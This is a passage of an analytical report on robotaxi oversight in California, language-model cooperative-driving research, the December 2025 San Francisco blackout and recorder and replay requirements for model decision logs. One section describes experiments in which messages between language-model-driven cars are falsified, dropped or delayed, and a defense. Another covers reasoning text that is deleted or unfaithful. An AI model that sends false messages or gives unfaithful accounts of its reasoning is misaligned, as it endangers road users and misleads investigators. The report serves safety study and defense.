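The order applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still run its robotaxis on surface streets and test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The DMV could not impose such a narrow order in August 2023, so it needed Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. The power to impose limited restrictions makes it easier for a regulator to justify acting early, because a mistaken restriction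 does less damage to the company.

#### How the DMV found out

Press accounts of the order do not explain how the DMV learned of the November incidents. Highway patrol officers saw the one on Interstate 280, and video of it was spreading online by the day of the order. Road crews, highway officials or Waymo could have reported the cars on Route 101. The department could have started an inquiry under the 2026 rules based on any of these sources.

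None of the regular reports for deployed fleets clearly covered the incidents. Waymo said there were no collisions, so the federal crash order probably did not apply. Nobody was in the driver's seat, so there was no driver takeover to report. Deployed fleets do not file braking reports. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a car was stuck in a lane long enough to need rescue. If one of the cars on Route 101 was immobilized, Waymo would not have to report it until December 31, seven weeks after the DMV issued its order.

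The officers on Interstate 280 could have issued a notice of noncompliance, the most useful of the new reports for this kind of failure. It should have reached the DMV within days. Press reports on the freeway order do not mention a notice for this incident, but if the officers did issue one, the new system worked quickly.

A mandatory report did cover the earlier incidents, but it came late. Federal law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect once it determines that one exists. Waymo's recall report reached NHTSA 62 days after the first Phoenix event and 25 days after the seven cars drove through the Bay Area closure. Waymo had to give California a copy the same day. In April, Waymo's safety committee was already reviewing six similar events outside California, but the company had no routine duty to warn the state. An early warning could have given the DMV a reason to ask about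 closures before the Bay Area cars drove into one.

The recall report also offers a limited explanation of the cause. As quoted by The Washington Times, it attributes the failures to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. In the first case, the software may have detected the cones and driven between them to avoid something else, while in the second it failed to recognize what the cones meant. These accounts don't establish whether Waymo's vision-language model had any part in either fault. To find out, a regulator would have to ask for the model's inputs and outputs, which Waymo could provide only if it had kept them.

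#### Waymo's reply and the current status

Waymo did not publicly dispute that the incidents happened. It emphasized that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, which the California order did not require. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept after 13 incursions in April and May, a recall, and three more cars in a closed zone in November.

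Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they can return to California freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). As of November 18, the order remained in force, and the DMV had given no date for a decision.

The DMV was slow to disclose its own action. The restriction took effect on November 11, but the DMV did not announce it until November 17, by email, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). For six days, other drivers and road crews on those freeways had no public notice that the state considered the cars an imminent hazard there.

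### Trade secrets and public records

Waymo sued in 2022 to keep the public from seeing information that the DMV already had. Someone had requested Waymo's application for a driverless deployment permit and related correspondence under the state's public records law. The DMV released a version with Waymo's redactions, which the requester challenged. The DMV then told Waymo that it would have to go to court to keep the redacted passages secret.

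Waymo sued the DMV in Sacramento in January 2022 to block the release of information that included how its cars handled emergencies, what the company would do if a car drove somewhere it was not supposed to, and how it analyzed collisions. Waymo argued that competitors could use these details, and that companies would share less with regulators if they expected everything to become public. The court sided with Waymo the following month.

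The argument about candor has some force. A permit application is useful to a regulator only if engineers write frankly about what their system cannot do, and they will be more guarded if a rival will read it. But the material also included information the public had good reason to want. A fire department needs to understand how a driverless car behaves in an emergency, and a general description of that behavior would tell a competitor little that it could not learn by watching the cars.

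Section 227.74 of the 2026 rules requires companies to supply a redacted copy and justify the redactions when they submit an application or other requested data, rather than after someone asks to see the document.

The section does not set a deadline for the DMV to check those justifications or list facts that companies must always disclose. It relies on existing law, which defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The time and place of a blocked lane would hardly qualify, since anyone on the street could see the blockage. The case for treating a monthly count of failures as a trade secret is also weak, because companies published their disengagement counts for a decade.

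Records from a language model would be much easier to keep secret. The instructions a company gives its model, the format of the messages between its cars and the data used to adapt the model to driving could all be valuable to a competitor. A decision log would contain some of this alongside the facts of the failure, so a company could plausibly redact most of it. The DMV would still receive the full log, but researchers and other manufacturers could not learn from the redacted parts. California's evidence code, which section 227.74 cites, denies trade-secret protection where it would tend to conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". That might help in an extreme case, but only if someone already suspected what the redacted parts contained.

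### What prompted the regulator to act

These cases involved six main actions, counting Pony.ai's two penalties separately and including Cruise's voluntary fleet cut in August 2023. Four followed events in public view: Uber's launch, Cruise's blocked streets, the October 2023 crash and Waymo's freeway incidents. A mandatory crash report prompted Pony.ai's first suspension and the DMV's own driver records prompted its other penalty, but routine disengagement filings prompted none of the six actions.

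The count is rough because most of the cases involved more than one source. For example, police and reporters knew about the Cruise crash immediately, but the fact that made it a disclosure case came from another agency. The source in the Waymo case is unconfirmed. Six actions in ten years also provide little evidence about less visible supervision. An official could read a filing and telephone the company without leaving a public record, and the DMV did use the 2017 filings to demand better descriptions from eight companies. The monthly and quarterly reports are too new to judge on this evidence.

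Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that annual self-reporting could have been the state's main warning system. It also shows the value of sending information to more than one regulator. The DMV said it learned that Cruise's car had moved again only by talking to another agency. If Cruise had answered to the DMV alone, that conversation would not have happened, and the department might still have believed that the car had stayed where it stopped.

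## How language models coordinate vehicles and how that fails

California's reports describe a single car stopping, braking hard or needing a person to take over. When cars agree on a maneuver by exchanging messages, a failure can begin before any of them moves, for instance when a message arrives late or two cars interpret it differently. Research prototypes are the best place to look for such failures because their developers have published how each step works.

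### From sensors to steering in CoLMDriver

In *CoLMDriver*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built what they call the first language-model system for cooperative driving that handles every step from sensor data to control signals. Each car runs two processes in parallel. A slow one uses language models to decide what the car should do and to negotiate with other cars. A fast one perceives the surroundings, plans a path and steers, so the car keeps driving while the language models are still running.

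Suppose a car on a ramp is about to merge just ahead of a car already on the highway. Each car has a front camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software turns the lidar data into a list of nearby objects and an overhead map of the area.

A vision-language model then receives the camera image, the object list as text, the car's speed and its route instruction. It proposes an intention, which consists of a direction, such as a left lane change, and one of four speed words: STOP, SLOWER, KEEP or FASTER.

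The cars also broadcast the points they plan to drive through. Software uses these points to find pairs of cars that could conflict, and it puts all linked cars into one group. If car A could conflict with B, and B with C, all three negotiate together.

Within a group, the cars take turns sending messages. A small language model writes each message from a prompt that contains the other cars' speeds and intentions, the conversation so far and a few traffic rules, for example that merging cars slow down for cars going straight. The message can't be longer than 18 words or name a specific speed. For example, a car on a ramp might send a message saying that it will slow down and asking another car to keep going.

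After each round, one car in the group runs an evaluator. A language model reads the conversation and reduces each car's promise to one of the four speed words. Every car plans a path from its assigned word and broadcasts it. A formula scores the paths for safety and efficiency, and the language model scores the conversation from 0 to 100 for agreement. If a score is too low, the evaluator adds a criticism to the prompts for the next round. When the evaluator finds agreement, the negotiation ends.

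Another neural network converts the direction, the speed word and the map into a series of waypoints. Two controllers, one for steering and one for speed, follow them using a standard formula:

x′ = K_P · x + K_I · mean(E) + K_D · (E_last − E_previous)

For steering, x is the angle between the last two waypoints, and for speed, it is the average distance between waypoints. E is a list of recent values of x, and the three K's are fixed weights. The output depends on the current value of x, its recent average and its latest change, which keeps the car from jerking.

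This stage receives the cars' messages to each other only as a direction and one of four words. This format makes the system fast and predictable, but it doesn't specify how hard to brake, where to stop or how long to wait.

### How well CoLMDriver drove

Liu and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their benchmark, InterDrive, has 46 routes on which two to eight cars must cross an intersection, merge or change lanes on conflicting paths. They ran the routes once with only those cars and once with 50 other vehicles, 50 pedestrians and 50 cyclists added.

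The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions. A run that finishes its route with one vehicle collision might score 60. The success rate is the share of runs with a perfect score.

| System | Score | Success rate | Score with traffic | Success rate with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLMDriver | 88.5 | 80% | 77.1 | 63% |
| Cooperation by fixed traffic rules | 78.4 | 72% | 69.7 | 57% |
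| CoDriving (cars share perception data) | 74.1 | 57% | 64.5 | 47% |
| TCP (single car) | 73.7 | 50% | 74.2 | 48% |
| LMDrive (single car with a language model) | 48.8 | 20% | 50.0 | 13% |
| UniAD (single car) | 35.2 | 11% | 37.1 | 11% |
| VAD (single car) | 25.4 | 2% | 25.2 | 2% |

CoLMDriver's score of 88.5 without traffic is probably too high. The benchmark has 18 intersection routes, 20 merging routes and 8 lane-changing routes. Weighting each system's published category scores by those numbers reproduces the total for all six competitors, but gives CoLMDriver a score of 85.1 and a success rate of 77 percent. With the lower score, its lead over fixed rules shrinks from ten points to seven. CoLMDriver's total with traffic does match its category scores.

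The corrected result is still good, but it comes mostly from merging and lane changes. At intersections without traffic, CoLMDriver and the fixed rules both succeeded on 72 percent of routes. With traffic, CoLMDriver succeeded on 44 percent and the rules on 50 percent, a difference of about one route. Negotiating in words therefore gave no measurable benefit at intersections over a simple rule about who goes first.

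The team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without any negotiation, the success rate was 13 percent. With negotiation but no grouping, it fell to zero because the cars kept stopping and completed only 10 percent of their routes. They had few collisions, so a regulator who counted only crashes would have rated this version as very safe.

### CoopReflect and CoLMIN

*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) changed how the cars learn to cooperate. Its cars send free-form English messages every half second of simulated time. When poor cooperation causes a collision or a standstill, each model reviews its own record of the event, discusses with the others what went wrong, and writes down a strategy that is added to its prompt for later drives.

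The researchers measured how many of the cooperating cars collided in six risky situations, including overtaking, merging and leaving a highway. With untrained models, 67 percent of the cars collided when merging, even though they could exchange messages. After debriefing, 7 percent did. In a negotiated overtake, the share that collided fell from 88 to 3 percent. However, each strategy was learned and tested in the same type of situation, which makes the task easier than ordinary driving.

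Communication sometimes increased collisions. At the highway exit, 53 percent of untrained cars collided when they could exchange messages, compared with 33 percent when they could not. Debriefing lowered the collision rate to an average of 18 percent, but the results varied so much between training runs that this average is unreliable.

The large model also needed about ten real seconds for each half-second decision. Cui and colleagues trained a small model to imitate its successful drives, which cut the time per decision to between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds. The small model doesn't write out any reasoning, so investigators have less to read.

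*CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps CoLMDriver's path planner and controllers but changes the negotiation. Each round produces several candidate plans instead of one. The evaluator gives each plan a combined score, weighted 50 percent for safety, 30 percent for agreement and 20 percent for efficiency, and accepts a plan that reaches 0.85. If none does, a language model suggests corrections. In longer negotiations, a second model checks for cars that keep repeating a rejected proposal. After three rounds, the system carries out the best plan it has found.

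Without added traffic, CoLMIN scored 90.1, compared with CoLMDriver's published score of 88.5 or recalculated score of 85.1. With traffic, its lead was under two points. Its success rate in lane changing rose from 50 to 63 percent, a gain of one route out of eight. The evidence that having several candidate plans helps is also weaker than it looks, because the scores Huang and colleagues give for that step match, to the precision they report, those CoLMDriver's developers had published for negotiation with a single plan.

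### What simulation leaves out

All three systems have driven only in CARLA, and the tests made coordination easier than it would be on a street. Software gave CoopReflect's cars an accurate description of everything in their view, so they did not have to recognize anything themselves. Other projects pause the simulation until every model has responded. Liu and colleagues did test the effect of delay and found that it cut CoLMDriver's score by about 7 percent, but only on merging routes.

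The cars in each group also run software from one developer. On a public road, a car might have to negotiate with another company's model or an older version of its own, or deal with a human driver who ignores the agreement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real deployment would add sensor noise, position errors, communication delays and more varied human behavior. Testing on recordings of real traffic does not solve the problem, because the recorded cars cannot respond to a new message.

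These results show that the methods can work under favorable conditions, but they can't provide a failure rate per mile. They are more useful for identifying types of failure. If a system fails in a simulator when messages arrive late, there is little reason to expect it to handle the delay better on a street.

### Failures within a negotiation

Cars keep moving while they negotiate, so they may run out of time to agree. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a baseline method reached a valid agreement in 34 percent of negotiations and took 8.1 seconds on average, while CoLMIN reached one in 86 percent and took 9.5 seconds. A car at 30 mph covers about 130 meters in 9.5 seconds. When CoLMIN falls back on its best plan so far, the cars carry out a plan that failed the system's own standard, and an outside observer could not tell.

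Cars that fail to agree can also end up waiting for each other. In Liu and colleagues' tests, pairs of LMDrive cars stopped close together, each yielding to the other. California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes a similar case in San Francisco in December 2025, when two empty Waymo cars touched at low speed while turning on a dead-end street and blocked a third. Staff had to drive them away. A failed negotiation could look the same, though nothing in the article suggests that these cars were negotiating through a language model.

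Late, lost and false messages have the best experimental evidence. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*, ran four cars that shared descriptions and intentions in words through 32 dangerous CARLA scenarios, then interfered with the messages in different ways:

| Condition | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Messages intact | 55.9 | 0.51 |
| No cooperation | 34.7 | 1.04 |
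| Messages lost | 39.6 | 1.49 |
| Messages delayed or repeated | 42.3 | 0.58 |
| Messages falsified | 30.3 | 0.55 |
| Messages falsified, with a defense | 51.3 | 0.49 |

Cars collided more often when messages were lost than when they had never had messages at all. One plausible reason is that a car set up to receive warnings treats the absence of one as a sign that the road is clear. Delayed messages did less harm in this test, but delay would matter more at higher speeds. A message that is two seconds old places a car traveling at 34 mph about 30 meters behind its real position.

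False messages produced the lowest driving score, below that of cars that did not coordinate. The defense recovered most of the lost performance by checking messages for suspicious content, comparing them with the receiving car's own sensors and with other cars' messages, and excluding senders it rated as untrustworthy. But the receiving car's sensors can't confirm a warning about something they can't detect, such as a pedestrian behind a truck, which is when a warning is most valuable.

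Gao and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, but a legitimate car in the fleet could send the same kind of message if its model misdescribed a scene. The experiment shows how much damage a false message can do once a car accepts it, but not how often cars would send one by mistake.

Two cars can also read an accurate message differently. "A vehicle approaching from the left" refers to opposite directions for two cars facing each other. Gao and colleagues address this by converting such phrases into distances and angles, adjusting them for the receiver's position and turning them back into words.

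CoLMDriver's prompts are also ambiguous about what yielding means. The prompt for writing messages has merging cars slow down to yield, while the prompt for summarizing the conversation has yielding cars stop. If a car on the ramp sends a message that it will slow down and yield, the evaluator could record SLOWER or STOP, and the car behind it would need to react very differently to each. One car writes the summary for the whole group, so they all receive the same interpretation, even if it is wrong.

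Cui and colleagues found that models had trouble understanding complicated messages from other models, even when the messages resembled ordinary English. With training, the cars settled on short signals such as "hold" and "go". The mechanism of this failure is clear, but none of these driving experiments measured how often two cars interpreted the same message differently. Outside driving, *Global Coherence* (2026) examines teams of language models that fail even though each member is right given the information it has. In its studies, supplying the missing shared information removed these failures, but changing how the models reasoned did not.

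The cars may also agree on something that the controller cannot carry out. A car traveling at 15 meters per second that agrees to stop 15 meters ahead must decelerate at v²/2d, or 225/30 = 7.5 meters per second squared, which is possible on dry pavement. If a wet road allows only 5, the car needs 22.5 meters and stops 7.5 meters past the agreed point. CoLMDriver checks planned paths before it accepts an agreement, but that check depends on the planner's accuracy. Its developers generated the planner's training paths from the chosen speed word, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the density of traffic, and included no term for slippery roads.

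No experiment isolates this failure. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared the evaluator's scores for final plans with what happened when the cars carried them out. On average, safety was slightly better than predicted, but efficiency was lower, at 0.155 instead of 0.198. These averages are reassuring about typical plans but provide little evidence about the rare plan that ends in a collision. Cui and colleagues describe a related problem in which untrained models exchanged sensible messages and then chose the wrong driving commands.

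### How often coordination itself is at fault

The best-known figures on coordination failures come from language-model agents that work on computer tasks. Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems in which several agents share a job, and sorted their failures into 14 types. About 42 percent of the failures came from flaws in how people specified or designed the system, such as unclear roles. Another 37 percent came from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that one agent did not pass on, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). The rest involved checking the work or deciding when to stop.

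These are shares of observed failures, so they don't mean that 37 percent of joint tasks fail through poor coordination. There is also no reason to expect the same proportions in traffic, where agents have seconds to act and cannot undo a mistake. But the study was large, with 1,642 annotated records according to *ToMAS* (2026). *ToMAS* adds that agents often fail to combine what each of them knows, even when their messages get through.

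When Huang and colleagues gave the driving system CoLMDriver a language model more than twice as large, its lane-changing score stayed at 59. Keeping the original small model but improving how the cars negotiated raised the score to 66. A regulator who asks only which model a fleet uses would therefore miss much of what determines how well the cars cooperate.

A single failure may also have several causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure. If a form had only one box for the cause, a company would have to choose between, say, a message's delay and a model's misreading of it.

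### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

Experiments with two to eight cars cannot show how a common-cause failure spreads through a fleet. The best evidence from California is a power failure that stopped hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis. The cars were waiting for people to answer them, so this was not a failure of negotiation between language models.

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports Waymo's statement that its cars had successfully passed through 7,000 dark signals.

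The system handled requests adequately for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the CPUC that at about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars sat at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people retrieved them after the others.

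Waymo's count includes stops caused by congestion or other drivers' behavior as well as by dark signals. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the total counts stops rather than cars. SFCTA also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage.

A simple queue explains why the trouble came on so suddenly. If remote assistants can answer 80 requests a minute, cars hardly wait when 70 requests arrive each minute. At 100, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. Each car follows a sensible rule, but they all need the same help at the same time. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the trouble an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi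 Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

A fleet that sent its difficult decisions to a central language model could fail in the same way if an unusual event made every car send a request at once. Automated answers would be faster than human ones, but computing capacity also has limits.

One of the stops blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline was therefore overloaded along with the remote assistants when the city needed it to clear the cars.

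The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them were reported as involving more than one vehicle. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because suspending a service does not remove the cars from the street. SFMTA considers its figures an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency.

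Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first declined to tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the total three weeks later but kept confidential where and for how long each car stopped, so the city could not work out which stops had blocked fire stations or bus routes. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, which should reduce requests.

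### Fleet-wide stoppages in 2026

A stoppage with a less certain cause followed in China on the night of March 31, 2026, when more than 100 of the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) relies on the city's traffic police for the scale of the event and gives no established cause. So many cars from one operator stopping together suggests a shared fault, perhaps in software or a network, but the number alone cannot show which.

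On July 4, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks display, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. They blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). The common cause was the crowd, which also held up human drivers, but a dispatcher that tracked battery levels across the fleet could have kept some of the cars away.

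### Which failures California's reports would show

The 2026 rules took effect four months after the blackout. Had they applied during it, only the stops that ended with a person retrieving or driving the car would clearly have counted as immobilizations, so the state might have received about 64 entries for 1,593 stops. Waymo would have had to state whether several of its cars were stuck close together, but not why they had stopped.

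The table covers failures that end without a reportable crash, because companies must report crashes that meet the federal criteria whatever caused them. "Partly caught" means that whether a failure is reported depends on how the event ends or how the company classifies it. The last column assumes a Level 4 robotaxi service, which files no routine reports of driver takeovers or hard braking. A police officer who witnessed a traffic violation could still issue a notice in any of these cases.

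| Failure and typical result | Testing with a driver | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| **No agreement in time:** cars wait for each other | Partly caught, if the driver takes over and the company calls it a malfunction | Partly caught, if a person has to move a car |
| **Late or lost message:** a car pulls out in front of another | Partly caught: a broken radio link fits the form, but a short delay may not count as a malfunction | Missed |
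| **Inconsistent readings:** both cars go, and one swerves | Partly caught, if the company treats a misreading as a malfunction | Missed |
| **False message accepted:** a car brakes for nothing | Partly caught, if it brakes hard enough on a road posted at 35 mph or more | Missed |
| **Agreement the controller cannot carry out:** a car overshoots its stopping point | Partly caught, through a takeover or hard braking | Missed |
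| **Common-cause failure:** many cars stop at once | Partly caught, as separate entries with nothing to link them | Partly caught: only cars that people must move, and linked only if they are within 50 meters of each other |

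## What investigators lose when the model's reasoning is not logged

Suppose two robotaxis negotiate a merge in words and then collide because the car on the ramp fails to give way. Sensor data can show where each car was, how fast it was going and when it braked, but not whether the car on the ramp had sent a message saying it would yield, whether the other car's message arrived late, or whether a model turned "I'll slow down" into the command KEEP. The model's command may even have been correct, leaving the controller at fault. Each of these faults needs a different repair, and an engineer who can't tell them apart may fix the wrong one and return the fleet to the road.

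The model's reasoning text may not exist, and if it does, it may be wrong, even though it seems the obvious place to look for an explanation. How much investigators lose without it depends largely on whether the company kept the rest of the decision log, especially the inputs, messages and outputs.

### Reasoning that is absent, deleted or misleading

Some models, such as CoopReflect's small one, never write any reasoning, so after a crash there is none to recover. If the company kept the inputs, messages and outputs, investigators can still establish what the model received, sent and chose. They can also rerun the model with one message removed. If the choice changes, they have good evidence that the message mattered. If the company kept only sensor data, investigators can establish how the car moved but have to guess at the rest.

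Other models write reasoning that the company's software then deletes. Investigators may lose, for example, a sentence showing that the model mistook a flagger's stop signal for a friendly wave. They can run the model again, but nobody can prove that the new text matches the original. An empty field in the log also looks the same whether the model wrote nothing or someone deleted what it wrote. The model's settings at the time could show which happened, but if the company did not keep those either, investigators can't rule out that it removed the text after the crash.

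A company may also keep reasoning text that is not faithful. Investigators can then establish what text the model produced and when, but not that this reasoning determined the car's path. Unfaithful text can do more harm than missing text, because a fluent explanation may end an inquiry too early. If the log gives a vehicle ahead as the reason for slowing, but the car braked because of an outdated message, an investigator who trusts the log will examine the cameras instead of the radio link.

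### What recorders keep

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for a deployment permit to certify that each of its autonomous vehicles has a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only, retrievable with a commercially available tool, and kept for three years. The recorder provisions do not mention a model's prompt, messages or reasoning text. Camera images that a model received might be saved as sensor data. A company could also treat a vehicle's radio receiver as a sensor and store incoming messages, but the provisions don't clearly require this.

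The California DMV asks for more in the safety case, where a company must describe its procedures for investigating incidents and finding their root causes. A company could describe its decision logs there. That would show what the company plans to keep, but it would be weaker than a minimum logging requirement for all companies.

Ordinary event data recorders are even less useful. Most new US vehicles have one, and it stores data from the seconds before a trigger such as an airbag deployment. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) notes that, as of 2024, US rules did not require these devices to record whether any automation was switched on. The UN regulation on such recorders, published by EUR-Lex, leaves out the location, date and time of the event. Without the time, investigators would struggle to line up the records of two cars, which they must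 do to reconstruct a negotiation.

Regulators outside the US have added a separate recorder for automated driving. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says it was originally meant to establish whether the person or the system was in control, which ordinary recorders could not do. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a general regulation on automated driving, No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It requires such a recorder so that safety-relevant data is available for oversight (UN News, 2026).

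The UN recorder keeps two kinds of data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. It time-stamps events such as the system being switched on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, or falling back to a safe stop. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also continuously records vehicle movements and sensor information. In April 2026 the responsible working group agreed to make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026). CoLMIN's negotiations lasted 9.5 seconds on average, so if a collision immediately followed a negotiation of that length, the images would miss its first 2.5 seconds.

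A companion document, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, requires companies to make the data retrievable through a publicly standardized interface, whether they store it on the vehicle or elsewhere. This would help investigators get records from a central dispatcher, which are unlikely to be stored in any car. But the summaries do not list prompts, messages between vehicles or reasoning text among the data.

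China's standard for vehicle data recorders, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), took effect on January 1, 2026. It divides recorders into Type I, which saves data around an event, and Type II, which records continuously. Buses and heavier trucks must have Type II, while makers of passenger cars can choose either type. A collision triggers a Type I recording, and so does a request by the automated system to brake harder than 5 meters per second squared. California uses the same deceleration in its braking reports, but China's standard requires the car to save data at that threshold even without a crash.

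*Intelligent and connected vehicle*, an earlier consultation draft from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, lists every field the recorders store. A Type I recorder covers 15 seconds before an event and 5 seconds after it, and a Type II recorder holds at least the last eight hours. Both store the steering and speed changes the system requested, along with outside images four times a second. They also store the type, position and speed of surrounding objects ten times a second, with room for at least nine objects. The recorded type is the one to which the system assigned the highest probability, so an investigator could discover that the system had classified a cyclist as a signpost.

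That is far more informative than California's requirement, but the draft's tables have no field for a prompt, a message from another vehicle or a reason. They include the recorder's software version but not the driving system's.

| Recorder | What starts a recording | Period | Prompts, messages or reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Collision | At least 30 seconds before | Not mentioned |
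| Ordinary event recorder | Crash or similar trigger | Seconds before | Not part of its purpose |
| UN automated-driving recorder | Collision or other trigger, plus time-stamped changes of mode | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 after | None listed in the guidance summaries |
| China, Type I | Collision or a request for hard braking | 15 seconds before to 5 after | None in the draft's tables |
| China, Type II | Runs continuously | At least the last 8 hours | None in the draft's tables |

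These recorders also cover only one vehicle each, which makes them poorly suited to investigating negotiations between vehicles. Suppose car A wrongly warns car B of an obstacle, B brakes, and a truck hits B from behind. California's recorder saves B's sensor data. Car A does not collide with anything, so nothing triggers its recorder to save data, although the mistake began there. A Chinese Type II recorder would preserve A's movements and the objects it detected, but not the warning it sent.

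The foreign rules do not bind a robotaxi in San Francisco. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comment on a related UN global technical regulation in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Each signatory decides how much of such a regulation, if any, to adopt into its own law.

### Replaying a decision

With a complete enough log, investigators can put the same inputs into the same model and watch what it does. They would need:

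- the exact version of the model, including any later training
- the full prompt, with any rules, earlier conversation and learned strategies that the software added
- the images as the model received them, after any cropping or compression
- the messages from other vehicles, in order and with their arrival times
- the sampling settings and the random seed
- the type of processor, the supporting software and the numerical precision

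The sampling settings matter because a language model can produce different answers to the same prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. Above zero, it picks using a sequence of random numbers, which can be reproduced by reusing the same starting value, called the seed.

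A company that rents its model from a supplier may not control all of this. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a seed and a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes. If the supplier has withdrawn the version that was running at the time of a crash, investigators cannot rerun it, even with a perfect record of the prompt.

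#### Why the same inputs can give different outputs

A replay can fail even at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 plus 0.004 back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

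A language model adds up a great many numbers, in an order that can depend on what else the server is doing. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process several requests together in a batch to save time, and that graphics processors divide up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still change when the same request is processed in a different one.

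Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affected a small model's token choices at 32,640 points. When they ran the same text twice by itself, the choices were identical. When they ran it in a batch of 32, the model's preferred token changed at 320 points, about 1 percent, in a common 16-bit number format. The preferred token changed at 45 points in a finer 16-bit format and at none in full 32-bit precision.

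If each token has a 1 percent chance of changing, about half of all answers would differ somewhere within 70 tokens, and each changed token affects everything the model writes after it. In a test on school math problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8 percent of the written answers differed depending on whether the model ran alone or in a batch.

The changes happen where no token was clearly the most likely. In another run, all 62 changes came at points where the two leading tokens' scores were within 0.05 of each other. These scores are logarithmic, so the leading token was at most about 1.05 times (e^0.05) as likely as the runner-up. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly found that numerical differences had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A replay will probably repeat a STOP that was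 almost certain, but it may not repeat a close choice between SLOWER and STOP, which is the kind of decision investigators are most likely to be asking about.

Companies can also overestimate how repeatable their systems are. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching had no effect on the scores when inputs were 512 tokens long, but it changed more than half of them when inputs were 384 tokens long and the batch size was 8 or 16. An engineer who tested only the longer inputs would have concluded that the system was perfectly repeatable.

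A model on board a single car can avoid this problem if it handles one request at a time. A central dispatcher can't easily avoid it, because it answers many cars at once and the number varies from second to second. Replay is therefore likely to be least reliable for central dispatchers, where one mistake can reach the most vehicles, and during a surge of requests like the one in the San Francisco blackout.

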